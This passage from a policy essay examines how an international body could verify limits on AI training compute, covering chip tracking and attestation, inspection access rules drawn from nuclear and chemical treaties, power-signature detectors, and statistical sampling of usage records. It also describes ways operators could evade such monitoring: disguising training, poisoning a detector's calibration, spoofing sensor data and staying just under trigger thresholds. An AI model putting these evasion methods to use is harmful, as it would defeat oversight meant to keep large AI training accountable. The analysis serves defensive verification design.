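Online traces are weaker evidence. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips through monitoring software that their operators had left open to the internet, at addresses that appeared to be in China. Lava cautioned that traffic can pass through China when the hardware is elsewhere, and said it had not established any breach of export controls, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). An inspection body could ask questions because of such a discovery, but could hardly base a finding on it.

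Power and construction records are better at revealing whole buildings. A site like the example needs a large grid connection, transformers and cooling equipment, which somebody has to order and install. But a thousand hidden chips draw only about 0.7 megawatts, and 120 draw 84 kilowatts, which could pass unnoticed in an ordinary commercial building. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources as supplements that are less robust than their main methods.

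Whistleblowers can reveal things that leave no public record, such as a hidden warehouse of chips. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up but are unsure how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Hiding 1,000 chips takes fewer people than hiding 20,000, so whistleblowers are also more likely to expose large violations than small ones.

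### Which tools could start soon

Krawec's study gives an idea of how soon a body could have some of these sources. Krawec sorted 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes according to whether the information comes from the state, the agency's own inspections, or other sources such as news reports. Krawec then looks for an AI counterpart to each tool, both for model development and for compute, and assesses its feasibility based on technical difficulty, the need for international cooperation, the willingness of those who would have to act, and whether it could be in use within a year.

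A database of open sources gets a high rating. The IAEA's system collects news, scientific articles and social media posts twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day correcting the results. A research group could build an AI version from patents, company announcements and shipping data without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. AI developers already publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks, and could add summaries of their compute use, but they would choose what to include. Hardware inventories get a low rating because no central body has the power to demand them.

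The ratings are one researcher's judgement of how easy each tool would be to introduce, not how much evidence it would produce. The low rating for inventories shouldn't discourage anyone designing an inspection body, since such a body is what inventories lack. The high rating for the database deserves more caution, because an operator planning a secret run won't announce it and analysts will mostly find what people forgot to hide. Krawec more broadly advises comparing information from all three kinds of source, as the IAEA does, which would help with both problems.

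### Nvidia as a source of evidence

Nvidia has sales records and now also collects data from some of its chips while they run. In December 2025 it announced an optional monitoring service for data-centre operators, and made it generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require the service for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US.

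The operator installs a small program on each server. According to Nvidia, the program reads the chips' power use, temperature, utilisation and errors, and sends the data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. It can't change anything on the server, and Nvidia has published its code so that operators can check what it collects. Operators can see their own chips on a dashboard and download reports to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where. Going by Wccftech's description of an early version, the location may be no more precise than the country.

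The power and utilisation data would be very useful to an inspection body because they could show, for example, 16 days of work near full load in March. But the service exists for operators and American export audits, so an international body would need its own right to see the data.

On Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the program can also check that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its built-in software, a process known as attestation. The chip measures itself and signs the measurements with a digital key, and a service at Nvidia compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand. It doesn't work on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, so the example site could send readings from its 20,000 chips but couldn't use attestation to back them up.

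Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as five sites like the example would hold. The new requirement does not cover neoclouds in the US. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reports that nobody yet knows when the requirement will begin, which generations of chips it will include or what will happen to companies that refuse. Some companies may adopt the tool voluntarily. An executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells servers in Malaysia, told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that his firm would do so if it helped customers get approval for chips. A government could use that incentive by making export licences conditional on reporting.

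The service only covers chips that have the program installed, however many companies join. The operator with 1,000 chips in a warehouse would not install it on them. Nvidia could notice the omission by comparing the chips in the service with its sales records, provided those records were complete.

Nvidia told the US government that its inspections had found Megaspeed's hardware where it should be. Bloomberg then analysed trade records and concluded that Nvidia's tally was 50,000 chips short because it had undercounted sales through hardware partners, according to Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US’ probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case*. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, they could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in under six days. Nvidia later said it had inspected more warehouses containing the missing hardware, but wouldn't say how many chips it had found.

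None of this proves that Nvidia hid anything. Huang told the Senate that the company had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, and that it had stopped selling to Megaspeed after inspectors could not check some shipments. But Hospodářské noviny reported that Megaspeed had been Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia, and a seller has an interest in a count that lets it keep selling. An inspection body can't base a finding on a count if the seller refuses to disclose the numbers.

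Foreign governments also have reason to doubt a check run by an American company. If Nvidia's service decides which chips pass, China would have to trust Nvidia, which is subject to American law, not to wrongly pass a friendly site or fail a Chinese one. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems with checks that rely on features built into chips.

The inspection body could reduce its dependence on Nvidia by running its own attestation service, with expected values that outside experts have checked, and by receiving the readings directly from operators. It should also get sales figures separately from chip makers, server makers and customs offices, so that it can compare their records to find mistakes. For older chips such as the H100s in the example, inspectors would still have to visit the site and check serial numbers by hand.

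## Powers of access to data centres, records and people

To check serial numbers by hand, inspectors have to get past the gate, and an operator with something to hide will open it only if a rule obliges it to. The rule has to specify how much warning the operator gets, which rooms and records the inspectors may see, what they may take away, and when a delay becomes a refusal. For the example site, the answers could look like this:

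| Power | Notice | Scope | Copies and samples | What counts as refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine visit | 24 hours, or none for visits on random dates | Declared halls, chip stores, inventory | Serial numbers, photographs from agreed spots | Inspectors wait over two hours and the operator raises no permitted objection |
| Continuous monitoring | None once the equipment is in place | Agreed meters, cameras and seals | The readings | The operator cuts a signal, or fails to restore it within 24 hours |
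| Access to logs | Two hours | Every job on every chip in the past two years | Totals leave the site, full logs stay there under seal | Logs are missing, late or altered |
| Interviews | Two hours | Staff whom the inspectors choose | The inspectors' notes | The operator withholds someone or sends a manager to listen |
| Special inspection | Two hours | Any room at a declared site | All of the above, plus extra measurements | Inspectors are still outside after an eight-hour dispute procedure |
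| Challenge inspection | 12 hours | Any place in the country, declared or not | Serial numbers, power readings, photographs | The state doesn't take inspectors to the place within 24 hours of their arrival, or they are still outside eight hours later |

### Visits and monitoring

The IAEA's model safeguards agreement, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, requires 24 hours' notice for a routine visit to a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice for most other plants. Inspectors may examine the records and make their own measurements, but may go only to "strategic points" that the agency and the state have agreed on.

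A day's notice does little harm if the inspectors are there to count chips. The example site's 20,000 chips fill about 2,500 servers weighing over 100 kilograms each, and the operator could hardly replace many of them overnight. But a day's notice defeats a check on what the chips are doing, because the operator can stop a forbidden run within an hour and start something harmless. The IAEA can partly avoid this problem because it is allowed to make some of its routine visits unannounced, on random dates.

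Unannounced visits would have to be very frequent to catch a two-week run in progress. With 12 visits a year on random dates, the chance that at least one falls during the run is about 38 per cent. With 52 visits it is 88 per cent, but visiting that often is close to stationing inspectors at the site permanently. This is the main argument for continuous monitoring, in which meters and cameras stay on the site and send data to the inspection body.

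Monitoring equipment needs people to maintain it. When North Korea kept inspectors out in the 1990s, the IAEA's video cameras at its declared sites stopped working for many months, as The Independent reported, and experts had to go in to change the film. A modern meter can report over a network, so the inspection body would notice at once if the readings stopped. The rule must then set how long a gap is acceptable. One solution is to count every hour without readings as an hour of training at the site's highest plausible speed. At the example site, a day without readings would then use up about a sixth of the limit. This gives the operator a strong reason to have the meter repaired quickly, and the inspection body would not need to prove that somebody broke it on purpose.

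### Logs and staff

Inspectors can use logs to examine a run after it has finished. MIRI suggests that they could also repeat a fraction of the logged work on computers that both sides trust. Two years of logs should be enough to reveal both fast violations and slow ones, such as the 289-day run on 1,000 chips mentioned earlier.

Developers will object to logs leaving the building, because the logs can reveal a model's size, its training schedule and failed experiments. The nuclear model agreement lets a state keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, as long as the IAEA can easily examine it again. An operator could likewise keep its full logs in a sealed store on the site, where inspectors would read them and could check them against any hash filed earlier. The inspectors would leave with only the FLOP total, dates and number of chips for each job.

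The right to take samples is harder to transfer to AI. IAEA inspectors can obtain duplicates of the samples that a plant takes for its accounts, and a few grams of uranium are of little use to a spy. The closest equivalent is a copy of the partly trained model, which may be the most valuable thing the developer owns. It would be safer to keep the copy on site in a safe that the operator and inspectors can only open together, and to open it if they disagree about what the training run was.

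Interviews need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues are as unsure about the value of interviews as they are about whistleblower programmes, because staff may be able to lie without being caught. Better lie detection might help, they say, but is easy to abuse. Even without it, inspectors could pick eight engineers from the staff list, ask each of them separately what ran in the second week of March, and compare the answers with the logs. Interviewing several people also protects any whistleblower among them, because the operator can't easily tell who talked.

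An employee may have a legal right to stay silent, so one person's silence shouldn't count as a refusal by the operator. But sending the employee on holiday on the morning of the inspection, or insisting that a manager sit in on the interview, should count as one.

### North Korea's refusal in 1993

The IAEA can ask for a special inspection, which goes beyond routine visits, when it considers the information from a state, including its explanations, inadequate. The model agreement sets no fixed notice period. The agency and the state consult, and the agency gets access to additional places "in agreement with the State". If they disagree, the IAEA's Board of Governors, on which member states sit, can declare the matter essential and urgent and call on the state to act without delay.

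The IAEA tried to use its special inspection powers in North Korea. Its analysis of samples suggested that the country had undeclared plutonium, and American intelligence had found two camouflaged sites that looked like nuclear waste stores. The agency first asked for an informal visit, which it thought North Korea would find easier to accept. According to the IAEA, it had never before used a special inspection for an undeclared site. On 9 January 1993 it signalled that it needed information under the special inspection articles, and later that month a mission to Pyongyang explained why.

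The formal request followed on 9 February. North Korea agreed to keep discussing the inconsistencies but refused access to the two sites, according to an IAEA report to the United Nations. On 25 February the Board called on North Korea to cooperate fully and, as the IAEA recounts, decided that access was essential and urgent. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had accepted inspections. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and referred the case to the UN Security Council. The Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* records that the Council called on North Korea to comply on 11 May and that North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June.

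The inspectors still didn't get into the two sites, and the dispute left the agency with less access than before. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that by November North Korea was also keeping inspectors out of places they had visited routinely.

The procedure let the Board find non-compliance without waiting for anyone to get inside. But that decision came 51 days after the formal request, enough time for the example site to complete three runs of 10^25 FLOP. The agency could also spend January on diplomacy without losing the evidence, because nuclear waste stays radioactive for years, whereas an operator can delete its logs in minutes. An inspection body for AI compute therefore needs a right of entry with a deadline in hours, and operators should have to preserve their records from the moment they receive notice.

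### Who can start or stop an inspection

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article, any member state can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member state. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The council has 41 members, so it takes 31 votes to stop an inspection. The requesting state and the state to be inspected may not vote.

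The nuclear test-ban treaty puts the burden on those who want an inspection. In the text published by CTBTO (2023), the organisation that prepares for the treaty's entry into force, an inspection needs at least 30 votes from a council of 51, so 22 members can block it by voting against or abstaining. The request must rest on technical data, such as readings from the treaty's earthquake sensors, and the accused state gets up to 72 hours to explain itself. The council decides within 96 hours of the request. Once a team is in the country, the burden shifts to opponents, and after the team's first progress report the inspection continues unless a majority of the council votes to end it.

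The chemical rule is better suited to a violation that takes two weeks. A government that doesn't want to offend anyone can abstain, which helps the inspectors under the chemical rule but the accused under the test-ban rule. The test-ban procedure also allows up to six days between the request and the team's arrival in the country, long enough for the example site to finish a run at its best plausible speed.

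Even the chemical rules are slow after the vote. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* annex gives a state at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the border. If the state disputes the boundary of the site, it has up to 36 hours to bring the team there, and the two sides can negotiate for another 72. It must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. Including the minimum notice, an undeclared site the size of the example would have five days, enough to complete 86 per cent of a run at its best speed. Most declared plants must admit inspectors within 27 hours of the team's arrival.

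While they wait to enter a site, chemical inspectors can film the exits and search departing vehicles, but not people or their private cars. These powers make sense for drums of nerve agent, but they wouldn't stop someone from removing a trained model. A model with 500 billion numbers takes up about one terabyte, so an employee could carry it out in a pocket or send it over a 100-gigabit-per-second network link in less than two minutes. Inspectors at a data centre can't realistically keep the model inside, so they should use the waiting time to secure the logs and meter readings.

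No state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, despite many accusations of violations. Cuba, for instance, accused the United States of breaking the treaty at Guantanamo Bay. On 14 April 2018 the US and its allies bombed sites in Syria in response to a chemical attack in Douma a week earlier. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

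The accuser has several reasons not to request an inspection. It may have to reveal how it learned of the site, it can expect a retaliatory request against its own laboratories, and it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. Both treaties also have penalties for abusive requests. The test-ban council can make the accuser pay for the preparations and suspend its right to request inspections. Such penalties discourage harassment, but they make a request riskier for an accuser whose evidence is good but incomplete.

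### Triggers without an accuser

Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA can already visit certain declared places without accusing the state of anything. It may do so "on a selective basis" to make sure that they hold no undeclared nuclear material, as quoted in PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* says the agency must give at least two hours' notice for certain inspections of declared facilities, or less in exceptional circumstances, and at least 24 hours' notice elsewhere. A state that receives such a visit can tell its public that the agency does this everywhere. But the protocol forbids the IAEA to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so officials have to choose where to go, and a government can complain about their choice.

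An AI rule could remove much of that choice by listing events that automatically lead to a special inspection. At the example site, these could be a meter sending no readings for 24 hours, more than 100 missing chips, or a week near full load that the declarations don't explain. The 16-day run in March would have triggered an inspection on the eighth day, without anyone having to accuse the operator.

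Automatic triggers produce false alarms. If the rule covers 200 sites and each has one harmless incident every two years, the inspectors will make 100 unnecessary visits a year. That is manageable. Special inspections were taken as an insult in 1993, but at this frequency they would be too ordinary to be one. A worse problem is that operators can also read the list of triggers. An operator who knows that 100 missing chips trigger a visit can remove 99, so the body also needs random visits.

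Neither method will find an undeclared warehouse that has no meters. To find one, the body will often depend on a tip from a national intelligence agency, as the IAEA did with the two North Korean sites. The accusing state could pass on the location in confidence, and inspectors could visit nine other places in the same month to help hide the source of the tip. However, the body would have to be willing to turn down weak tips, or rivals would use it to look inside each other's buildings.

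### What access gives away

An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks builds on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is so rare. They argue that a state needs to see enough to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses in the rival that the inspecting state could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is therefore possible only if some level of access is enough to expose cheating but still safe for the state that grants it. The problem is worst when states can't monitor from outside and the forbidden activity takes place in the same building as permitted activities.

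A related comparison by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe shows how much inspection depends on the technology. A missile silo is large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who checks it may see valuable commercial processes. The article places AI compute between the two. A large cluster is easy to find but may run research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes on the same chips. To find out what the example site did in March, inspectors would ask how its chips are connected, how heavily they were used and what they ran. The answers could also reveal how quickly the country can mobilise computing power and which sites serve its military.

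The article tests the argument on an imagined US-China agreement much like the rule in the example, except that large runs need monitoring rather than approval. A jointly run secretariat compares records of chip use with inventories and asks for access when something looks wrong. The article assumes that both sides want to avoid surprises. If one side expects a lead in AI to be lasting and decisive, it has little reason to warn its rival, however good the inspections are.

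Negotiators have failed to agree on this point before. In early 1963 the US and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban would need inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. According to the article, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could tolerate, rather than technical calculations. The Soviet side also had to consider how much spying it would put up with. The two sides disagreed on other issues too, and the treaty they signed that year didn't cover underground tests.

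For AI, quotas this small would be useful only if meters or intelligence showed inspectors when to visit. If inspectors chose their dates at random, three visits a year to the example site would have an 11 per cent chance of coinciding with a two-week run, and seven would have a 25 per cent chance. A quota also gives a state an incentive to break the rules after its last inspection of the year, because it knows that no more will come until January.

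The usual answer to Coe and Vaynman is managed access. Under the chemical convention, a state can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether listed substances are present. In exceptional cases, it can admit only one inspector to a room. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' doubts another way, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting them look in from the doorway.

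These methods work less well in a data centre because the inspector has come to examine the computers, which are incidental at a chemical plant. Covering a server hides the evidence along with the secrets, and a glance through the doorway shows only that the hall contains servers. The more useful precedent is the restricted chemical test, which shows only whether a banned substance is present.

A *War on the Rocks* article proposes building this into the whole system, a requirement it calls "filterability". Evidence of compliance should be separable from everything else, both technically and institutionally. The inspected state should also be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on their promise to ignore the rest. The article acknowledges that nobody knows whether monitoring of frontier AI compute can achieve this against a determined state.

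Even filtered answers reveal some information. A series of reports that contain only totals can show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if someone combines them with satellite pictures, job advertisements and power data. Governments also have to consider what better AI will be able to infer from the same records in ten years. The article's main claim is that better analysis catches more cheating but also extracts more secrets from the same data, which makes states less willing to share it.

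This worry shouldn't be taken too far, because how much information leaks depends heavily on how much the inspectors collect. A power meter that reports every minute produces more than 500,000 readings a year, while a device on the site that reports once a week whether the total stayed within the declaration produces 52 answers a year. The weekly reports are far less useful to a spy but also less useful to an inspector, so the detailed readings should stay in a sealed store on the site for as long as the logs do, and inspectors should open them only after an anomaly.

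In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues also regard this trade-off as the central political challenge for some agreements. They propose special-purpose monitoring devices in data centres and a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where computers could test sensitive records without showing them to the other side. They think rules on computations in data centres are unverifiable today but could become verifiable after about five years of serious effort. Until then, an inspection body would have to protect secrets mainly through procedure. One of their simpler recommendations, keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, would help straight away. If a military programme has its own building, inspectors can visit the commercial one without seeing the military work.

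### An access protocol for the example site

Suppose the inspection body sees the unexplained full load in March and gives notice of a special inspection. The operator and the inspectors agreed on the following list when the site opened:

| Subject | What inspectors see | What the operator may mask |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Every hall and rack, the cables between racks, serial numbers picked at random | Customers' names, equipment that contains no AI chips |
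| Power | Readings for each hall over the past two years | Detailed readings outside the disputed dates |
| Jobs | Dates, number of chips and FLOP total for each job | Code, training data, the model itself; customers appear as numbers |
| Network | Capacity of the outside links and volume of traffic | The content of the traffic |
| Staff | Private interviews about what ran and when | Personnel files, questions about training methods |

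The list should be complete, so that the operator can't add to it when inspectors arrive. Governments tend to prefer more freedom. When the US accepted the Additional Protocol, it attached an arrangement that listed "particular, but not all" of the measures it planned to use to protect sensitive information, according to the presidential papers in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*. An incomplete list may be tolerable if inspectors have months, but in AI inspections a dispute over an unlisted measure could last longer than the run.

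The state can deal with some of the delay before inspectors travel. It should approve a pool of inspectors in advance and give them multiple-entry visas, as states do under the Additional Protocol. It should also settle how inspections fit its domestic law. In the US, for example, the U.S. Code's *Procedures for complementary access* allows a warrant to limit what IAEA inspectors may do. If a site needs a warrant, the government should apply for it when the notice arrives, so that inspectors don't spend the first day waiting for a judge.

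Now suppose the inspectors arrive at 8:00 and the operator refuses to open one hall, which holds 2,000 chips, because a customer does military work there. The dispute could run as follows:

1. By 8:30 the operator seals a full copy of the logs and meter readings in the store on the site. It does this in every dispute, whatever the objection.
2. By 9:00 it states in writing which item on the list it is protecting and offers another way to answer the question, such as admitting one inspector or providing the readings from the hall's power cable.
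3. By 11:00 the inspectors accept the offer or explain what it would leave unanswered. Meanwhile they work in the other halls.
4. By 14:00 three referees decide by video call. Each side named one of them in advance and those two chose the third, and two votes are enough.
5. By 16:00 the operator carries out the decision, or the inspectors record a refusal.

Eight hours is about 6 per cent of a run at the site's best speed. The nuclear model agreement also provides for three arbitrators, but it gives each side 30 days to name one. Naming the referees beforehand saves that time. They would decide only about access, and the operator could argue later that the inspectors had no right to come.

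A fixed physical rule can prevent some disputes. Inspectors under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe looked for tanks and other heavy weapons. *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection* lets the host keep inspectors out of a building whose entrances are all no more than two metres wide, since a tank wouldn't fit. Servers are too small for a rule about doors, but they need electricity, so the rule for AI compute could exempt rooms whose power supply is below 100 kilowatts. That is enough for about 140 H100s, which would need more than five years to reach 10^25 FLOP. The limit should apply to the combined supply of all the rooms closed to inspectors, or an operator could spread a large cluster over many small rooms.

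The military hall is well above that limit. Its 2,000 chips would need about 58 days at their best speed to reach 10^25 FLOP, so they can't have completed the suspected run alone in 16 days. If the inspectors can confirm from the hall's power cable that it holds no more chips than declared, and can check that no fast link connects it to the other halls, the referees can reasonably let it stay closed to inspectors. The inspectors would then look for the run among the other 18,000 chips. They would also have to return within 58 days, because the chips in the closed hall could otherwise complete a forbidden run.

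If the inspectors are still denied access after the referees rule in their favour, they record what they asked to see, what the operator offered and when. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could treat refusal as a breach in itself, or presume from it that the state is hiding a violation. In either case, the inspectors need a record that shows exactly who refused them access.

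## Measuring what the chips were used for

Once inspectors have access to a site, they still have to find out what the chips did, and no single instrument measures that. Counting the chips gives an upper limit on the work the site could have done. Meters and network records narrow the range, and inspectors can check the operator's account by rerunning parts of the work.

### Counts and seals

Once inspectors have confirmed that the example site has 20,000 H100s, they know it can't have performed more than 2.5 × 10^25 16-bit operations in 14.5 days. That is two and a half times the limit, so the chip count alone doesn't show that the operator complied, but most of the later calculations start from that count.

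A count of chips is reliable only for the day inspectors make it, but seals can extend it. Inspectors close a server or cable joint with a tag that should show a mark if anyone opens and refits it. On the next visit, they check a random selection of tags instead of recounting everything. They can also seal spare chips in a store and leave them out of the site's capacity. An intact seal is good evidence that nobody has moved or swapped the hardware, but it does not provide evidence about the software.

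A capable state may be able to defeat a seal. In a working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya (2026) doubts that full protection against tampering can be achieved in the near future, and therefore proposes that cameras, sensors or guards also watch the equipment.

### What electricity use reveals

Power records and satellite pictures can lead inspectors to a building, but they don't show what it is used for. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts around the clock, and according to *How to Catch a GPU*, that load looks no different from those of other large electricity users. An owner can also generate power on site, which keeps it out of the utility's records. Combining the two sources helps somewhat, since a data centre that looks like an ordinary warehouse may still draw a suspicious amount of power.

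A meter inside the site measures energy more precisely, but inspectors then have to convert energy into operations:

total energy = declared operations × energy per operation + hidden operations × energy per operation + overhead

Inspectors know the total energy used and the declared operations. The energy per operation varies with the number format, the clock speed and the numbers in the calculation, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this variation on Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100. A 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). If the declared work could plausibly have used twice as much energy as it did, the difference could have powered hidden work without making the total look suspicious.

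Kimpson and colleagues calculated the most hidden work that a power reading can't rule out, as a share of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared format. If inspectors know only the reading and the declared format, that share is 1.16. It can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster format. Real schedules may never reach this worst case, but the researchers also ran one that hid 0.41 while using no more energy than an honest job. The next table applies these figures to the example site, on the rough assumption that they hold for H100s and for a whole building. Each row assumes inspectors also know everything listed in the rows above it.

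| What inspectors also know | Most hidden work, as a share of capacity | Time in which the site could hide 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 5 days |
| What the declared work costs when they repeat it at the same clock speed | 0.34 | 17 days |
| That hidden work costs at least as much as a typical piece of a language model | 0.071 | 82 days |
| That the chips were never cold and idle | 0.059 | 98 days |

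A power meter alone therefore can't rule out a forbidden run, but together with the other checks it could give inspectors about three months instead of five days. The second row depends on knowing the clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues found no way to measure it that could be deployed today. Without that measurement, repeating the work leaves the share at about 1. The third row is an assumption about what a cheater wants to compute.

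### Recognising training by its rhythm

Inspectors can also look at how a building's power use changes over time. In a large training run, all the chips calculate together and then exchange results, roughly once a second, so power use rises and falls in a regular beat. Chips that answer customers' requests draw power less regularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this beat even when it drifts. The program needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, which is far less demanding than putting equipment on every chip.

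A probe around the power cable of a single chip picks up finer detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, trained a classifier on five-second recordings from an Nvidia H200 running 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Training stood out mainly because the chip's power use drops briefly when it updates the model. Their classifier needs examples of training to learn from, whereas Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded only the permitted work and had the detector flag anything that didn't resemble it.

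| Method | Tested on | Ordinary training | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter for the whole building | Simulated data | At least 96% of runs found in five minutes | 27% found in five minutes, 87% in a day |
| Chip probe, trained on examples | 1,610 recordings of one H200 | 97% of all recordings classified correctly | 48 to 88% found, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Chip probe, permitted work only | 23.4 hours on one H200 | At least 99.9% found | At least 99.9% found |

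The last row looks best partly because the test was easier. Kimpson used one small model and didn't include the disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp had the most trouble with. The building meter hasn't yet been tested at a real data centre, and it responds to any periodic load, including some unrelated to AI.

Disguising training also slows it down. In small-scale tests, the changes that best hid training from the building meter increased the compute needed for the same result by 93 to 267 per cent. At the example site, a run that normally takes 14.5 days would then take 28 to 53, giving other methods more time to detect it.

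False alarms affect how inspectors can use these detectors. The building meter's figures for five-minute observations are based on a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, or about three false alarms a day at one site. For day-long observations the rate is 0.1 per cent, so 200 sites would produce about one false alarm every five days. The chip probe raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 20,000 chips would produce about 55,000 a day. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips raising alarms at the same time, which a large training run should cause.

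A detector that raises few alarms may still not be working. Kimpson found that if an operator slipped 18 five-second stretches of training into the 340 five-second recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the detector missed the best-hidden run entirely and raised no extra alarms. Inspectors therefore have to watch these recordings being made. They should also test the detector later with training they arrange themselves. Some of that training should be disguised, because the spoiled detector still caught ordinary training.

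### Reports signed by the chip

Chips already measure their own power use, temperature and activity. If a chip digitally signs each reading, inspectors can confirm which chip sent it and that nobody altered it on the way. If inspectors also send the chip a new random number to include in each signed reading, the operator can't pass off an old reading as new.

The weak point comes before the signature. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that software under the operator's control reads the sensors and could supply invented numbers or a recording of an earlier, permitted job. The signature would then certify a false reading. A remedy would be a protected path from sensor to signature and monitoring software whose integrity the chip can prove, but Kimpson and colleagues say neither exists yet. Nvidia's attestation doesn't fill the gap because it doesn't show what the chip computed.

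Both governments would also have to trust the manufacturer. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the traces of other elements mixed into its silicon. They added no circuits, so the change was almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Cankaya concludes that researchers should largely give up on building an AI chip that two rival states can both trust.

### Re-running parts of the work

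Inspectors can repeat some of a chip's work instead of relying on its usage records. Yonadav Shavit set out an early plan for this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally log a snapshot of the model in their memory, and the developer would keep enough information about the training run for inspectors to check how the snapshot was produced. Inspectors could repeat a short stretch of training and see whether it led to the logged result.

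Later designs still repeat the calculations, but they take their evidence from separate equipment, such as the network taps described below, instead of trusting a log kept by the operator's chips. They have also had to deal with rounding. A chip rounds the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and a repeat may not match exactly even if the operator reported the work honestly.

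*OVIG* (2026) checks training by comparing gradients (the adjustments that training makes to the model) and accepts differences within a range found by experiment. In the scheme from *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the developer divides training or inference into blocks and records a hash of the state at each boundary. A checker can then rerun any single block and compare the results within a tolerance. A wider tolerance rejects fewer honest results but lets a dishonest developer deviate further without being caught.

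Training is harder to sample than inference because each step starts from the result of the last. An evaluation room with 200 H100s could repeat a one-second training step of the whole example site in under two minutes, but only from the exact state of the model just before that step, which can take up a terabyte or more. If the operator saves that state once an hour, inspectors who pick a step at random may have to repeat nearly an hour of the site's work to reach it, which would take their 200 chips up to four days. A customer's request is much easier to repeat, since inspectors need only the finished model, the request and some technical settings.

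### How many samples are enough

Inspectors can't repeat everything, but a small random sample can be very effective. Let f be the share of records that are false. One random pick misses the false records with probability 1 − f, and n independent picks all miss them with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 per cent of the records are false, 300 samples will catch at least one with 95 per cent probability. If 0.1 per cent are false, it takes about 3,000. In general, the number of samples needed for 95 per cent probability is about three divided by f, the fraction of records that are false. The total number of records doesn't matter, so a large site needs no more samples than a small one.

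In the example, the operator declared that the chips mostly served customers in March, but used them for 16 of the 31 days on a run of about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly over the limit. If each record covers one chip for one hour, about half the records are false, and five samples have a 97 per cent chance of including a false one. If the operator spreads a run of 10^25 FLOP over a year, about 4 per cent of the records are false, and 75 samples give a 95 per cent chance of including one. Under the compute accounting described earlier, inspectors would have to verify 96 per cent of that year's chip-hours. Sampling requires far fewer checks because inspectors need only a good chance of finding a false record, not an account of every hour.

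These figures hold only if inspectors choose records at random and the operator can neither predict the choice nor rewrite a record after learning which ones they want. If the operator files a hash of each record in advance, inspectors can detect any later change, because nobody can find different data with the same hash. The record stays secret because nobody can work back from the hash to the data.

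The records must also be complete, because a run on unrecorded chips cannot appear in the sample, however many records inspectors check. The formula assumes that every check of a false record exposes it. If checks expose only 80 per cent of the false records they examine, inspectors need about 375 samples instead of 300.

The amount of computing each record covers also affects how many records inspectors must check. If the operator files one record per job, the forbidden run might be one of 1,000 records, and inspectors would have to check 950 of them for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. They should use records that each cover a small amount of computing, or sample records in proportion to their chip-hours.

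### The low-trust reference design

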